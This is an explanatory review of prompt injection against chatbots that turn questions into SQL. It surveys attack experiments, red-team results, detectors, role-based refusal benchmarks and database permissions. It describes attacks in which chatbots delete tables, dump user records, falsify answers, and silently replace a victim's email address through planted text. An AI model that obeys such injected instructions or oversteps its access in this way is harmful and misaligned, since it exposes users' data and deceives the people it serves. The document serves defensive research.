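# Detecting prompt injection against chatbots that query databases

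## How a chatbot reaches a database, and where a detector can sit

A database chatbot answers questions in ordinary language by looking up the answers in a database. Companies build them because many people who need something from a database cannot write SQL, the language used to query databases. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes the SQL for them.

The model writes its database query from the user's message, so a malicious message can produce a malicious query. This is a special case of prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Researchers have tried to catch such messages by judging what the user is trying to achieve with each request, by tracking how the user's questions develop during a session, and by turning the evidence into a risk score that determines whether the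 chatbot answers or blocks the request.

### One question, from typing to answer

Researchers call the translation step text-to-SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of more than 100 papers and technical resources, define it with two inputs: a question *q* and a schema *S*, which is the list of the database's tables and their columns. The output is the most probable query given both:

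$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

The query counts as correct if it runs and returns the answer that the question implied. The formula has no term for who is asking or what that person may see, so a query that returns every customer's bookings is correct whenever a user asks for them. Any access control has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose an airline customer, logged in as number 4127, types "When is my flight to Paris?" Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Become Payloads*, describe the layers that such a message passes through:

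1. The interface, here a chat window, takes the message and forwards it.
2. Orchestration software (LangChain is a common choice) receives the message and builds a prompt for the model. The prompt typically holds the developer's instructions, the schema and the customer's own words.
3. The language model returns a query, for instance `SELECT flight_no, departs_at FROM bookings WHERE customer_id = 4127 AND destination = 'Paris';`
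4. The orchestration software sends the query to the database, which runs it with the rights of whatever account the developer gave the chatbot.
5. The database returns the matching rows, in this case one.
6. A formatting step turns the row into something readable, and the interface displays it.

The customer never typed "4127", so the software had to take that number from the login, and the model had to put it in the right place in the query above. Dave and colleagues list this kind of step among the hard parts of the task, along with turning "last year" into a range of dates. Unless the database enforces its own limits, only the condition on `customer_id` keeps other passengers' bookings out of the answer.

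In real use, a customer may ask a follow-up such as "And the return?", which makes no sense without the previous turn. CoSQL, a benchmark of such conversations that Dave and colleagues describe, has over 3,000 dialogues and more than 30,000 turns, or about ten turns per dialogue. Newer systems also work as agents that inspect the schema, run exploratory queries, look at intermediate results and repair their own errors. One innocent question can then produce several queries, some of which probe the structure of the database much as an attacker would.

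### The attacks

Classic SQL injection dates from the 1990s and involves no language model. A vulnerable program pastes whatever a visitor types in a web form directly into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL where the programmer expected a name, the database executes the fragment.

Prompt injection does something similar to a language model. It is direct when the user types the injected text and indirect when the text sits in data that the model reads. An email or a web page can carry an indirect injection, and so can a database row, if the formatting step passes the returned rows to a model to phrase the answer. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column on security guidance from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes a similar case. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, a channel that the organisation trusts even though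 using it requires few privileges. An employee's AI assistant later reads the text and acts on it with the employee's much greater rights. The possible results include a dump of whole databases.

Prompt-to-SQL injection is direct or indirect prompt injection that makes the chatbot produce a harmful or unauthorised database query. Researchers have demonstrated it on common orchestration frameworks. The attacker does not need to know SQL, because the model writes the query.

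*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, rates indirect injection as the greater danger in general, because it arrives from outside sources and has a much broader attack surface. That ranking probably fits an assistant that reads email better than an airline's booking chatbot, since any stranger with an account can message the chatbot, which is designed to turn those messages into queries.

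Attackers have different aims, and the aim affects which defences might work. An obvious aim is to steal other people's records. Some attackers want to learn the structure of the database (the names of its tables and columns, its version, its user accounts), which is worth little by itself but makes a later theft easier. Others want to change or delete data, or to overload the server with a query that takes so much computation that nobody else gets an answer. Motlagh and colleagues add an aim from the older SQL injection literature, which is to run the attacker's own code on the machine.

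### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the query in advance with an empty slot, and the application sends the visitor's text separately to fill the slot. Whatever that text contains, the database engine treats it as a value to look up, not as a command.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* treats prompt injection as a modern form of the classic injection flaws. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against relying on that comparison. Its author, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, grants that prompt injection and SQL injection both look like a confusion of data with instructions. The two sources differ on what that similarity implies for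 the fix.

A database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and a fix for SQL injection can enforce that distinction. A language model does not make this distinction. It receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which part of the prompt is data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They can make attacks harder, but on this view prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

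David C bases this argument on how current models work, without experimental evidence, and presents it as likely rather than certain. Database chatbots give a further reason to believe it. A parameterised query protects the slots in a query whose structure the programmer has already fixed. In text-to-SQL, the user's words determine that structure, meaning which tables, columns and conditions the query uses. Parameterisation would work as before if a developer let the model only choose from a fixed menu of queries and fill in the values. But users could then no longer ask whatever they like, which is the reason for having the chatbot.

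David C instead compares the language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a component with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the organisation has to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every control is in place.

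In practice this means asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools that the model can call. In the airline's case, the attacker could do anything the chatbot's database account can do. David C therefore recommends relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that work the same way every time, and endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool. David C treats detection as a supporting measure and warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

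The Top 10 for LLM Applications, the industry's main reference list, takes much the same position. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released the 2026 edition in August, with contributions from hundreds of AI security experts, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the definition, which covers any input that "alters the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend". This is broader than the definition above because it doesn't require an attacker, so a legitimate user's clumsy message can qualify. According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI systems, OWASP classes injection as direct when the input comes from the user or someone with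 the user's access, and indirect when the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. OWASP also notes that nothing equivalent to a parameterised query exists for prompt injection.

Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking rests mostly on expert opinion. Respan explains that OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to a collection of 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight it hard, so fewer clean attacks reach public incident databases. That may well be right, but the count would look the same if successful attacks were simply uncommon. Either way, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the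 model may do and what its output can reach.

### Four places for a detector

A detector is any component that labels or scores a message, a query or a session as malicious. It can sit at any of four points along the path of the Paris question.

The earliest place for a detector is on the incoming message, before the language model has processed it. Motlagh and colleagues put two detectors there, a list of suspicious keywords and characters and a small language model trained on attack patterns. Blocking an attack at this point leaves nothing to undo. But the wording of a message often does not show whether it is an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that the same instruction can be a prompt injection in one setting and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system's policy permits. A request for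 the names of everyone on tomorrow's Paris flight is routine from a gate agent and a privacy breach from a passenger. A detector that uses only the text cannot tell them apart. Keyword lists are also weak, in David C's view, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways.

A detector can recover some of the missing context by watching the session, meaning the messages one user sends in one sitting, in order. A question like "And the return?" makes sense only within the session, as do behavioural signals such as repeated rewording or a run of refusals. David C expects most attackers to need several tries before an attack works, and recommends logging enough to notice the failed calls those tries leave behind. Detection is delayed because a pattern takes several messages to appear, and an attack that succeeds in the first message leaves no pattern.

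A detector that checks the generated SQL works with a language much more regular than English, so a command to delete a table is recognizable however the user phrased the request. Motlagh and colleagues place their last layer here, with a list of forbidden commands, and note that it also stops dangerous queries the model produced by accident. Theft is harder to detect here than damage. A query for another passenger's booking can differ from the legitimate one by a single digit in `customer_id`, so the detector needs the logged-in user's identity as well as the query.

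The last place for a detector is after the database replies and before the user gets the answer. Here it can check whose records came back and how many, and look for planted instructions before a model reads the rows. It can't prevent a query from deleting data or overloading the server, because the query has already run. It also misses information that leaks outside the returned rows. In the timing attacks that Motlagh and colleagues describe, the attacker learns about the database from how long it takes to respond, and the rows may contain nothing unusual.

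### How to score a detector

Most of the evidence about detectors consists of a few percentages. Many detectors give each message a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the message. The table shows the same detector at two thresholds, using invented counts for 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
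| Attacks flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Attacks let through | 20 | 5 |
| Legitimate messages flagged | 45 | 180 |
| Legitimate messages let through | 855 | 720 |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Precision | 64% | 35% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, which is 80 of 100 at the higher threshold. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, here 80 of 125, and it also depends on how common attacks are in the traffic. Lowering the threshold catches 15 more attacks but wrongly flags 135 more legitimate messages.

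F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. It gives the two equal weight, although a stolen customer list and a wrongly refused question rarely do equal harm. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the detector labels correctly, can be more misleading. It is 93.5% at the higher threshold, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90% on the same messages.

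All these figures describe a fixed set of messages, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, for example by rewording a request until it gets through. A detector with high recall on last year's attacks may therefore have much lower recall on attacks written to evade it.

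## Attack experiments on database chatbots, and what permissions stop

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) coined the term prompt-to-SQL injection and ran the first experiments on it in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, which had circulated since 2023. The final version, published in 2025 as *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues), added tests on real applications and changed one of the defences.

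The researchers focused on LangChain and LlamaIndex, the two most popular frameworks they found that let a model write and run SQL. The relevant code is very similar in both, and the attacks they developed on LangChain also worked on LlamaIndex.

### Attacks on a test chatbot

The researchers built a small job-marketplace site with a chatbot. Its database had a table of users, including their email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job postings. The chatbot's account could read both tables and run any kind of statement, so nothing in the database itself would stop an attack. Like any visitor, the attacker could use only the chat window and the job-posting forms, and could not see the source code or the schema.

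LangChain has two ready-made designs for chatbots that query databases. An SQL chain runs a single query per question, while an SQL agent can run several and examine the results between queries. Pedro and colleagues attacked both designs, using GPT-3.5 as the chatbot's model, and ran each attack 20 times.

LangChain's default prompt has no rule about which data a user may see or change. With that prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, altered records and returned the whole user table in every run. The researchers then added rules to the prompt telling the model never to modify the database and to return only the logged-in user's data. Direct attacks got around both rules in every run.

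Two more attacks were indirect. The attacker planted text in a job posting, and the chatbot read it while answering another user. The first attack was meant to make the chatbot give other users false information about the available jobs, and it worked every time on the SQL chain and 60% of the time on the SQL agent. The second needed an agent because it took more than one query. The planted text made the chatbot replace the victim's email address with the attacker's, then answer the victim's original question without mentioning the change. This could let the attacker take over the account. The second attack worked in all 20 runs.

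The 100% success rate shows only that an attack text, once found, keeps working when someone repeats it on a model set to give nearly the same output each time. It doesn't measure how hard the text was to find, and the researchers' own first attempt to get around the ban on modifying data failed. The red-team results are a better guide to that difficulty. The researchers hired two security analysts to test the site by attacking it, and 75 of the 361 red-team prompts worked, or about one in five. That rate is still a serious risk for a chatbot that lets people try as often as they like, but a monitor could notice the 286 failed attempts.

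Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Five of the seven models were reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot, and every attack worked on all five, except that one only partly succeeded on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. These two models changed the victim's email address but then either revealed the change in the answer or got stuck in a loop. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions rather than to recognition of the attack. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and attacks on it needed more elaborate prompts.

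Each red-team analyst also had up to three hours to attack each of five open-source applications, which the researchers ran on their own machines. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that were possible. A language model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11, with up to 40 tries for each combination. Attacks that needed to write to the database were impossible on one application, Dataherald, because its code blocks any query that writes, whatever query the model generates.

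### Four defences and their cost

Pedro and colleagues built four defences as an add-on to LangChain. Query checking parses the generated SQL and lets through only queries that read data. It added an average of 0.7 milliseconds. Query rewriting narrows each query to the rows that the user may see, and took 1.87 milliseconds. In the airline example, a query for every flight number in the bookings table would become:

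`SELECT flight_no FROM (SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE customer_id = 4127) AS own_bookings;`

The inner query keeps only customer 4127's rows, so the outer query cannot return anyone else's. Preloading puts the user's own data into the prompt before the conversation starts, so the model may not need to query the database for it. This suits small amounts of data, since long prompts cost more and models can accept only a limited amount of text. The last defence, an LLM guard, is a second language model without database access. It reads the returned rows and stops the process if they seem to contain an injection.

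| What the attacker achieves | Success, SQL chain | Success, SQL agent | Defences that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a table | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Changes records | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Copies out the user table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Modifies data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Reads another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
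| Falsifies answers to other users | 100% | 60% | LLM guard |
| Changes a victim's record through planted text | Not possible | 100% | Query checking, LLM guard |

Query checking and rewriting work the same way every time, however the attacker phrases the request. The LLM guard is a detector, so its value depends on its recall and false positive rate. Of 60 texts the red team planted, a guard using GPT-3.5 caught 55% when it saw only the returned rows, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it also had to write a brief thought before deciding. With GPT-4 the figures were 98%, 95% and 93%, a drop of about three texts, which could easily be chance. Rebuff, an open-source, general-purpose prompt injection detector, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4.

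In a larger test, the best version of the guard caught all but five of 1,120 planted texts (99.55%). Many of these were machine-made rewordings, so the set is probably less varied than its size suggests. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results, but GPT-4 had invented those results, and a sample that small is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%. The red team had also written its attacks against chatbots without a guard, and Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at the guard itself might get past it.

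The guard is by far the slowest of the four. To speed it up, the researchers put a small classifier in front and called the large model only if the classifier found nothing. This cut the total time for the 60 planted texts from 147 seconds to 64. An airline probably wouldn't save as much time, because nearly all its traffic would be harmless, and harmless rows have to pass through both models.

### Newer models and newer systems

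The models in those experiments are now several generations old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, reported in August that techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues no longer worked on the newer models they tried. They did not try to improve the prompts, so the finding applies only to old, simple attack texts, and a determined attacker might still succeed.

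For their own experiment, they built a concert-ticket assistant that looked up events by fetching web addresses, and tried to make it fetch administrative pages that only the server itself could reach. This attack involves no SQL, but it is closely related to prompt-to-SQL injection because the model is a confused deputy in both. They tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials per scenario.

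All 40 direct attacks succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B, and none succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Two of the four direct scenarios failed in every trial against Gemini 3 Pro, but in the other two it leaked user records in 7 of 10 trials and performed an unauthorised deletion or similar change in all 10. The ten trials of each scenario took place in a single conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as it went on. Zero successes in ten trials is therefore weaker evidence than zero successes in ten separate conversations would be.

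Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and instructed the model to refuse all others. This stopped the direct attacks on every model. It was less dependable against an indirect attack hidden in a concert review, and the results varied by model. The attack's success rate fell from 5 in 10 to zero for GPT-oss 120B but rose from 6 in 10 to 10 in 10 for Llama. The extra instructions may not have caused the rise, because the researchers had also adapted the planted text to the new prompt.

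*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) is closer to the database case. It tests data agents, which are chatbots that answer analytical questions by running a series of SQL queries and often Python code. The researchers defined 14 attack techniques and produced 25 versions of each, using the real table and column names of the target databases. They ran these on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent, and repeated them on one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with three other language models. In total, they ran 3,075 tests.

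The researchers chose all the attacks in advance and did not adjust them after seeing the results, so the success rates are lower than for the hand-refined attacks of 2023. On the open-source agents, between 59% and 77% of the attempts to make the agent do something unauthorised had no effect. Some of these attempts failed because one agent, DataInterpreter, often could not connect to the database.

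The table gives success rates for seven of the techniques. Each rate is based on 25 attacks, so a difference of 4 percentage points represents one attack.

| Aim of the attack | DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2 | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get SQL planted in the data executed | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
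| Get a forbidden query accepted late in a long session | 12% | 12% | 28% | 44% | 0% | 24% |
| Gain wider access through forged claims in the data | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Rebuild protected records from permitted queries | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 0% | 12% |
| Distort an answer through a false rule in a document | 12% | 12% | 8% | 52% | 80% | 84% |
| Cause one very expensive query | 8% | 12% | 24% | 32% | 24% | 12% |
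| Trap the agent in a repetitive search | 8% | 0% | 8% | 56% | 80% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 resisted every attack in the concert-ticket experiment, yet it let planted SQL through in nearly half of the attempts here. One possible reason is that SQL in a data field looks like part of an analyst's normal work, while a request to open an administrative page looks suspicious. Another is that Wang and colleagues count any unauthorised effect as a success, even one limited to a single answer. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that newer models are no longer vulnerable.

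Databricks blocked nearly all attempts at unauthorised actions, and its agent often cited the policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues credit instructions that stay in force throughout the session. But Databricks, like BigQuery, also ran behind its own access-control system, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the permissions. Access control does little against attacks that mislead or overload a service. Both services remained very easy to mislead, and Databricks was easy to overload.

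### What the database itself can enforce

The 2023 version of the paper by Pedro and colleagues included restricted database permissions among its four defences. The final version replaced them with query checking because a LangChain add-on cannot set permissions inside the database, but it still recommends that developers restrict permissions.

Under the principle of least privilege, the chatbot's database account has only the rights that the current user's task needs. The airline could start with a read-only account. If the model then writes a command to delete the bookings table, the database rejects it. The airline could also limit the account to certain tables and columns, for example flights and bookings but not payment cards or staff records.

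Neither measure stops customer 4127 from reading another passenger's booking, since the chatbot needs access to the bookings table. To prevent this, the airline needs a row-level rule, a condition that the database itself applies whenever the account uses a table. If the rule requires `customer_id` to match the logged-in customer, a query for every booking to Paris returns only customer 4127's one booking. The result is the same whether the model left that condition out of its query by mistake or because of an attacker's instructions.

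A row-level rule works only if the database can identify the user behind each request. Wang and colleagues point out that many data agents connect through one shared account, which can read far more data than most users are allowed to see. Because every request comes from the same account, the database cannot apply different limits to different users. The airline has to pass the customer number from the login to the database by a route that neither the customer's message nor the generated SQL can alter. If the model supplies the number, an attacker only has to get it to supply another customer's number.

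Permissions also have to fit the chatbot's task. A chatbot that lets passengers change their seats needs to write to the database, but the airline can restrict it to the seat column of the passenger's own bookings. An attacker who hijacks it can then change only their own seat, which they were already allowed to do. A gate agent needs a different rule, perhaps one that gives access to all bookings on the flights the agent is working.

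Database permissions would have blocked six of the seven original attacks, all but the one that falsified answers. A read-only account would have stopped the four that changed or deleted data, including the one that replaced a victim's email address, and row-level rules would have stopped the two that read other people's records. This is a deduction from how permissions work, since the final paper instead tested query checking and rewriting, which do similar jobs outside the database. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend combining read-only roles and lists of permitted tables with a check on the structure of each query.

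### Can a model keep to a user's role?

A simpler approach is to tell the model what each user may see and have it refuse everything else. Two benchmarks measure how well this works. Both use role-based access control, in which an organisation attaches permissions to roles such as "sales analyst" and then gives each user a role.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used two standard text-to-SQL test sets, Spider and BIRD, and defined four roles for each database, from full access to almost none. A fixed program determined which questions each role could answer from the tables and columns open to it. The model had to write a query for those questions and refuse the rest.

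With GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, the harder set, the F1 for refusals was 0.70 when a single prompt had the model both decide whether to refuse and write the query. It rose to 0.85 when one call wrote the query and a separate call checked it against the role. Even then, about 5% of the forbidden requests got through, and more than a fifth of the refusals were wrong. Longer policies lowered scores, with the two-step method falling from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones. Training on examples helped mainly with familiar material. A Mistral model that the researchers trained on Spider reached 0.93 on new Spider questions but only 0.66 on BIRD.

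Those were mostly small models. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, a paper from July, tested larger ones as well, on 21,502 combinations of question and role across 53 databases. A language model proposed the roles, and four people with database experience checked that they were plausible. The correct decision follows from a simple rule. If $\mathrm{Perm}(Y^*)$ is the set of permissions that the reference query needs, and $\Pi_r$ is the set that role *r* has, then

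$$\text{allow if } \mathrm{Perm}(Y^*) \subseteq \Pi_r, \text{ otherwise deny.}$$

Each permission specifies a table, a column and an operation, so a role may be able to read a column but not change it.

GPT-5 violated the policy in 2.6% of cases on Spider, 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which has larger databases and includes requests to change data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better on LiveSQLBench, at 13.3%, but refused legitimate requests in 8.6% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter Snowflake model built for text-to-SQL had a violation rate of 65% on BIRD. About 65% of the BIRD cases call for a refusal, so the model practically never refused.

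These rates overstate the leakage, however, because Fei and Yang also count a violation when the model should have refused but wrote a query that touches only permitted columns. The user then gets a wrong or irrelevant answer, but no forbidden data. Such queries made up about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD. Its overall violation rate was 12.7%, but it tried to read forbidden columns in roughly 4.5% of all cases.

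Hiding the forbidden columns from the model reduced violations for some models, but for GPT-5-mini it more than doubled them, to 26.8%. GPT-5-mini guessed the names of hidden columns more often and refused less. Training one open model cut its violation rate on Spider from 50% to under 6%, but the model then wrongly refused 20% of all cases, having refused none before.

Row-level rules matter most to the airline, but there is little evidence on them. In a trial with 298 cases, GPT-5 violated the policy in about 2% and wrongly refused in 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar figures, and DeepSeek's V3.2 Coder violated the policy in half the cases.

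Fei and Yang therefore leave final enforcement to deterministic rules in the database. They found that a model could reason correctly about a restriction and then write a query that broke it. They argue that a model that understands roles still makes the chatbot more useful. If the database rejects a query, an honest user gets only an error, while a better model might have explained the refusal or found a permitted way to answer.

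Both benchmarks contain only ordinary questions, with no attempts to trick the model. A hostile user would presumably cause violations more often than these rates suggest, which strengthens the case for enforcing permissions in the database.

### Limiting what the chatbot can do next

Permissions limit what a query can reach. Developers can also limit the chatbot itself, so that hostile text has less influence over its actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. Like David C, they treat detectors as helpful but not as a guarantee.

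The strictest of their designs is the action selector. The developer writes a fixed list of actions, which can include SQL queries with blanks for the model to fill in, and the model can only choose from that list. This is the fixed menu that would make parameterised queries work again, and it restricts the user in the same way. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues pair it with context minimisation, in which the software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query. If a customer slips in an instruction to promise a large discount, it can't influence the reply, because the model writes the reply without seeing it.

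For an SQL agent, which has to handle open-ended questions, they choose a looser design called plan-then-execute. The model lists every step before it reads any untrusted data, and the software carries out only those steps. For "When is my flight to Paris?" the plan might be to query the bookings table once and then phrase the answer. Text planted in a booking could not add a command to change somebody's email address, since the plan has no such step.

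Two gaps remain. Planted text can still corrupt the data that passes through the planned steps. For example, it could make the chatbot report the wrong departure time or change the contents of an email sent as part of the plan. The design also gives no protection against malicious instructions in the user's own message, because the plan comes from that message. An attacker who asks for every passenger's booking would get a plan to fetch them all. This second gap is the larger one for a chatbot open to the public, and the database's permissions have to close it.

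Plan-then-execute also has a drawback for newer agents, which choose each step based on what the previous one returned. A strict plan prevents this. A developer could allow some feedback, such as error messages but not table contents, but each exception would have to be checked for text that an attacker could control.

### Harms that permissions leave

Suppose the airline's chatbot reads only the tables it needs, the database shows each user only the permitted rows, and the software fixes the plan in advance. Some harms are still possible, and a detector is meant to catch them.

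A gate agent may look up any passenger on the day's flights. An agent who uses the chatbot to find out when a former partner is travelling, and with whom, stays within the role's permissions, and so does a thief who has stolen the agent's password. Both role benchmarks would count the chatbot's answers as correct because the role permits them. Signs of misuse have to come from the purpose of the requests or their pattern, such as repeated searches for one person with no connection to the agent's work.

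Users can also work out forbidden facts from permitted answers. Fei and Yang give the example of a role that may not see salaries but may see hourly wages and hours worked. They leave such inference out of their benchmark because ordinary role-based permissions don't cover it. Wang and colleagues tested it and rebuilt protected records from series of permitted queries in 8% to 44% of attempts on the open-source agents. A detector that judges each query separately would have little evidence of such an attack.

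Permissions don't stop injected text in stored data when the reader has a legitimate need for the data, as airline staff do for the special requests in a booking. A read-only account prevents the staff's chatbot from changing records, but the chatbot can still give staff false information. The 80% and 84% success rates on Databricks and BigQuery show how readily an agent can accept a false rule that contradicts the database. In the BigQuery test, the researchers gave the agent the planted document as plain text, so the 84% measures how the agent handles false evidence, not how easily an attacker could get the document to the agent. Detectors like the LLM guard are meant to catch this kind of planted text.

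An attacker can also overload the system without accessing forbidden data. A user can ask for a comparison that sounds reasonable but forces the database to match every row of one large table with every row of another. On LAMBDA, one of the open-source agents, successful attacks of this type took on average 46 times as long as a normal request. Eight ran past the researchers' 30-minute limit, including one whose query combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each. A time limit on each query would have cut these attacks short. It would do less against a repetitive search, in which an agent can exhaust its resources through a long series of queries that each take little computation. This attack worked on Databricks in 80% of attempts. To stop it, the airline would need a limit on the whole session, which is awkward to set because a thorough analyst may also run many queries, each refining the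 last.

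## Laboratory tests of classifiers that judge one request at a time

Most published detectors take a single piece of text, either the user's latest message or a tool's output, and label it as an attack or as harmless. They do not see the user's earlier questions. These detectors are easy to add to a chatbot. They are also easy to test, because a test needs only labelled texts, not a working database.

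### How each kind of classifier reaches a verdict

Suppose the airline's chatbot receives two messages. In one, customer 4127 asks to cancel the flight to Paris. In the other, someone claims to work in the airline's IT department, tells the chatbot to ignore its rules, and asks for every passenger's bookings.

A keyword detector flags any message that contains a word, phrase or character pattern on its list. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses a typical list, with patterns for orders to ignore instructions, attempts to extract the chatbot's instructions, role-play and encoded text. The fake IT message would match if it used one of the listed phrases. The cancellation would pass unless the developer had listed "cancel". Keyword rules are fast and easy to explain.

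A similarity detector keeps a store of known attacks. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then measures how closely the new message's vector *u* points in the same direction as each stored vector *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If a stored attack is (4, 3) and a new message is (3, 4), their cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A message at (−3, 4) would score 0. With a threshold of 0.83, the detector flags the message at (3, 4) and passes the one at (−3, 4). A reworded attack usually has a vector close to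 the original's, but a new kind of attack may not be close to any stored one.

Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a very simple one in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. It removes punctuation, numbers and common words, then gives each remaining term a weight that is high if the term is frequent in the message but rare in other messages. A linear classifier combines these weights into a score and blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. On more than 2,000 unseen prompts, it caught 96.5% of the attacks but also blocked 13% of the harmless messages. Removing numbers would be a serious problem for the airline, because a request for customer 4127's bookings and a request for customer 4128's would become the same text.

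Most current detectors use a small language model instead, which takes word order into account. Developers fine-tune it, meaning they train an existing model further, on examples of attacks and harmless text. For each message, the model produces one number for "attack", $z_a$, and one for "harmless", $z_h$, and a standard formula turns them into a probability:

$$p(\text{attack}) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a} + e^{z_h}}$$

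If the two numbers are 2 and 0, the probability is 0.88. Two widely used detectors of this type are Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the security company Protect AI.

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a second large language model to judge whether a message contains a prompt injection. Pedro and colleagues did this to check rows returned by the database. The second model receives a description of prompt injection, the message, and perhaps a few examples, and returns a verdict or a score. This is slow and expensive, and the second model might follow instructions in the attacker's text.

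Intent comparison is a more specific check, in which the judge model first works out what the message asks for, then decides whether that falls within the task the operator has permitted. The airline chatbot's task includes cancelling a booking but not listing every passenger's bookings, however the sender phrases the request.

Developers often combine these methods. *Palisade* (Kokkula, Aashishkumar and colleagues, 2024) ran keyword rules, a fine-tuned model and an LLM judge on each message, and blocked the message if any of them flagged it. An attack then has to get past all three, but a harmless message is blocked if just one wrongly flags it.

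### An early comparison on the same attacks

Gakh and Bahsi published one of the first side-by-side tests of these methods, *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, in June 2025. They built a chatbot that answers questions about documents and wrote 11,000 messages that made it reveal its own instructions. They ran these and 1,000 harmless messages through three open-source products: LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. The table shows how some of the individual methods performed.

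| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules (Rebuff) | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity to known attacks (Rebuff) | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Protect AI's fine-tuned model (in Vigil) | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| LLM judge using GPT-3.5 (Rebuff) | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| LLM judge using GPT-4o (Rebuff) | 86.8% | 2.1% |

The keyword rules covered only one style of attack, and even within that style, a message could get through by using a single unlisted synonym. The similarity search mostly recognised attacks already in its store. Rebuff's recall was 72% on plain requests with disguised spelling, and rose to nearly 100% after the researchers added disguised examples to the store.

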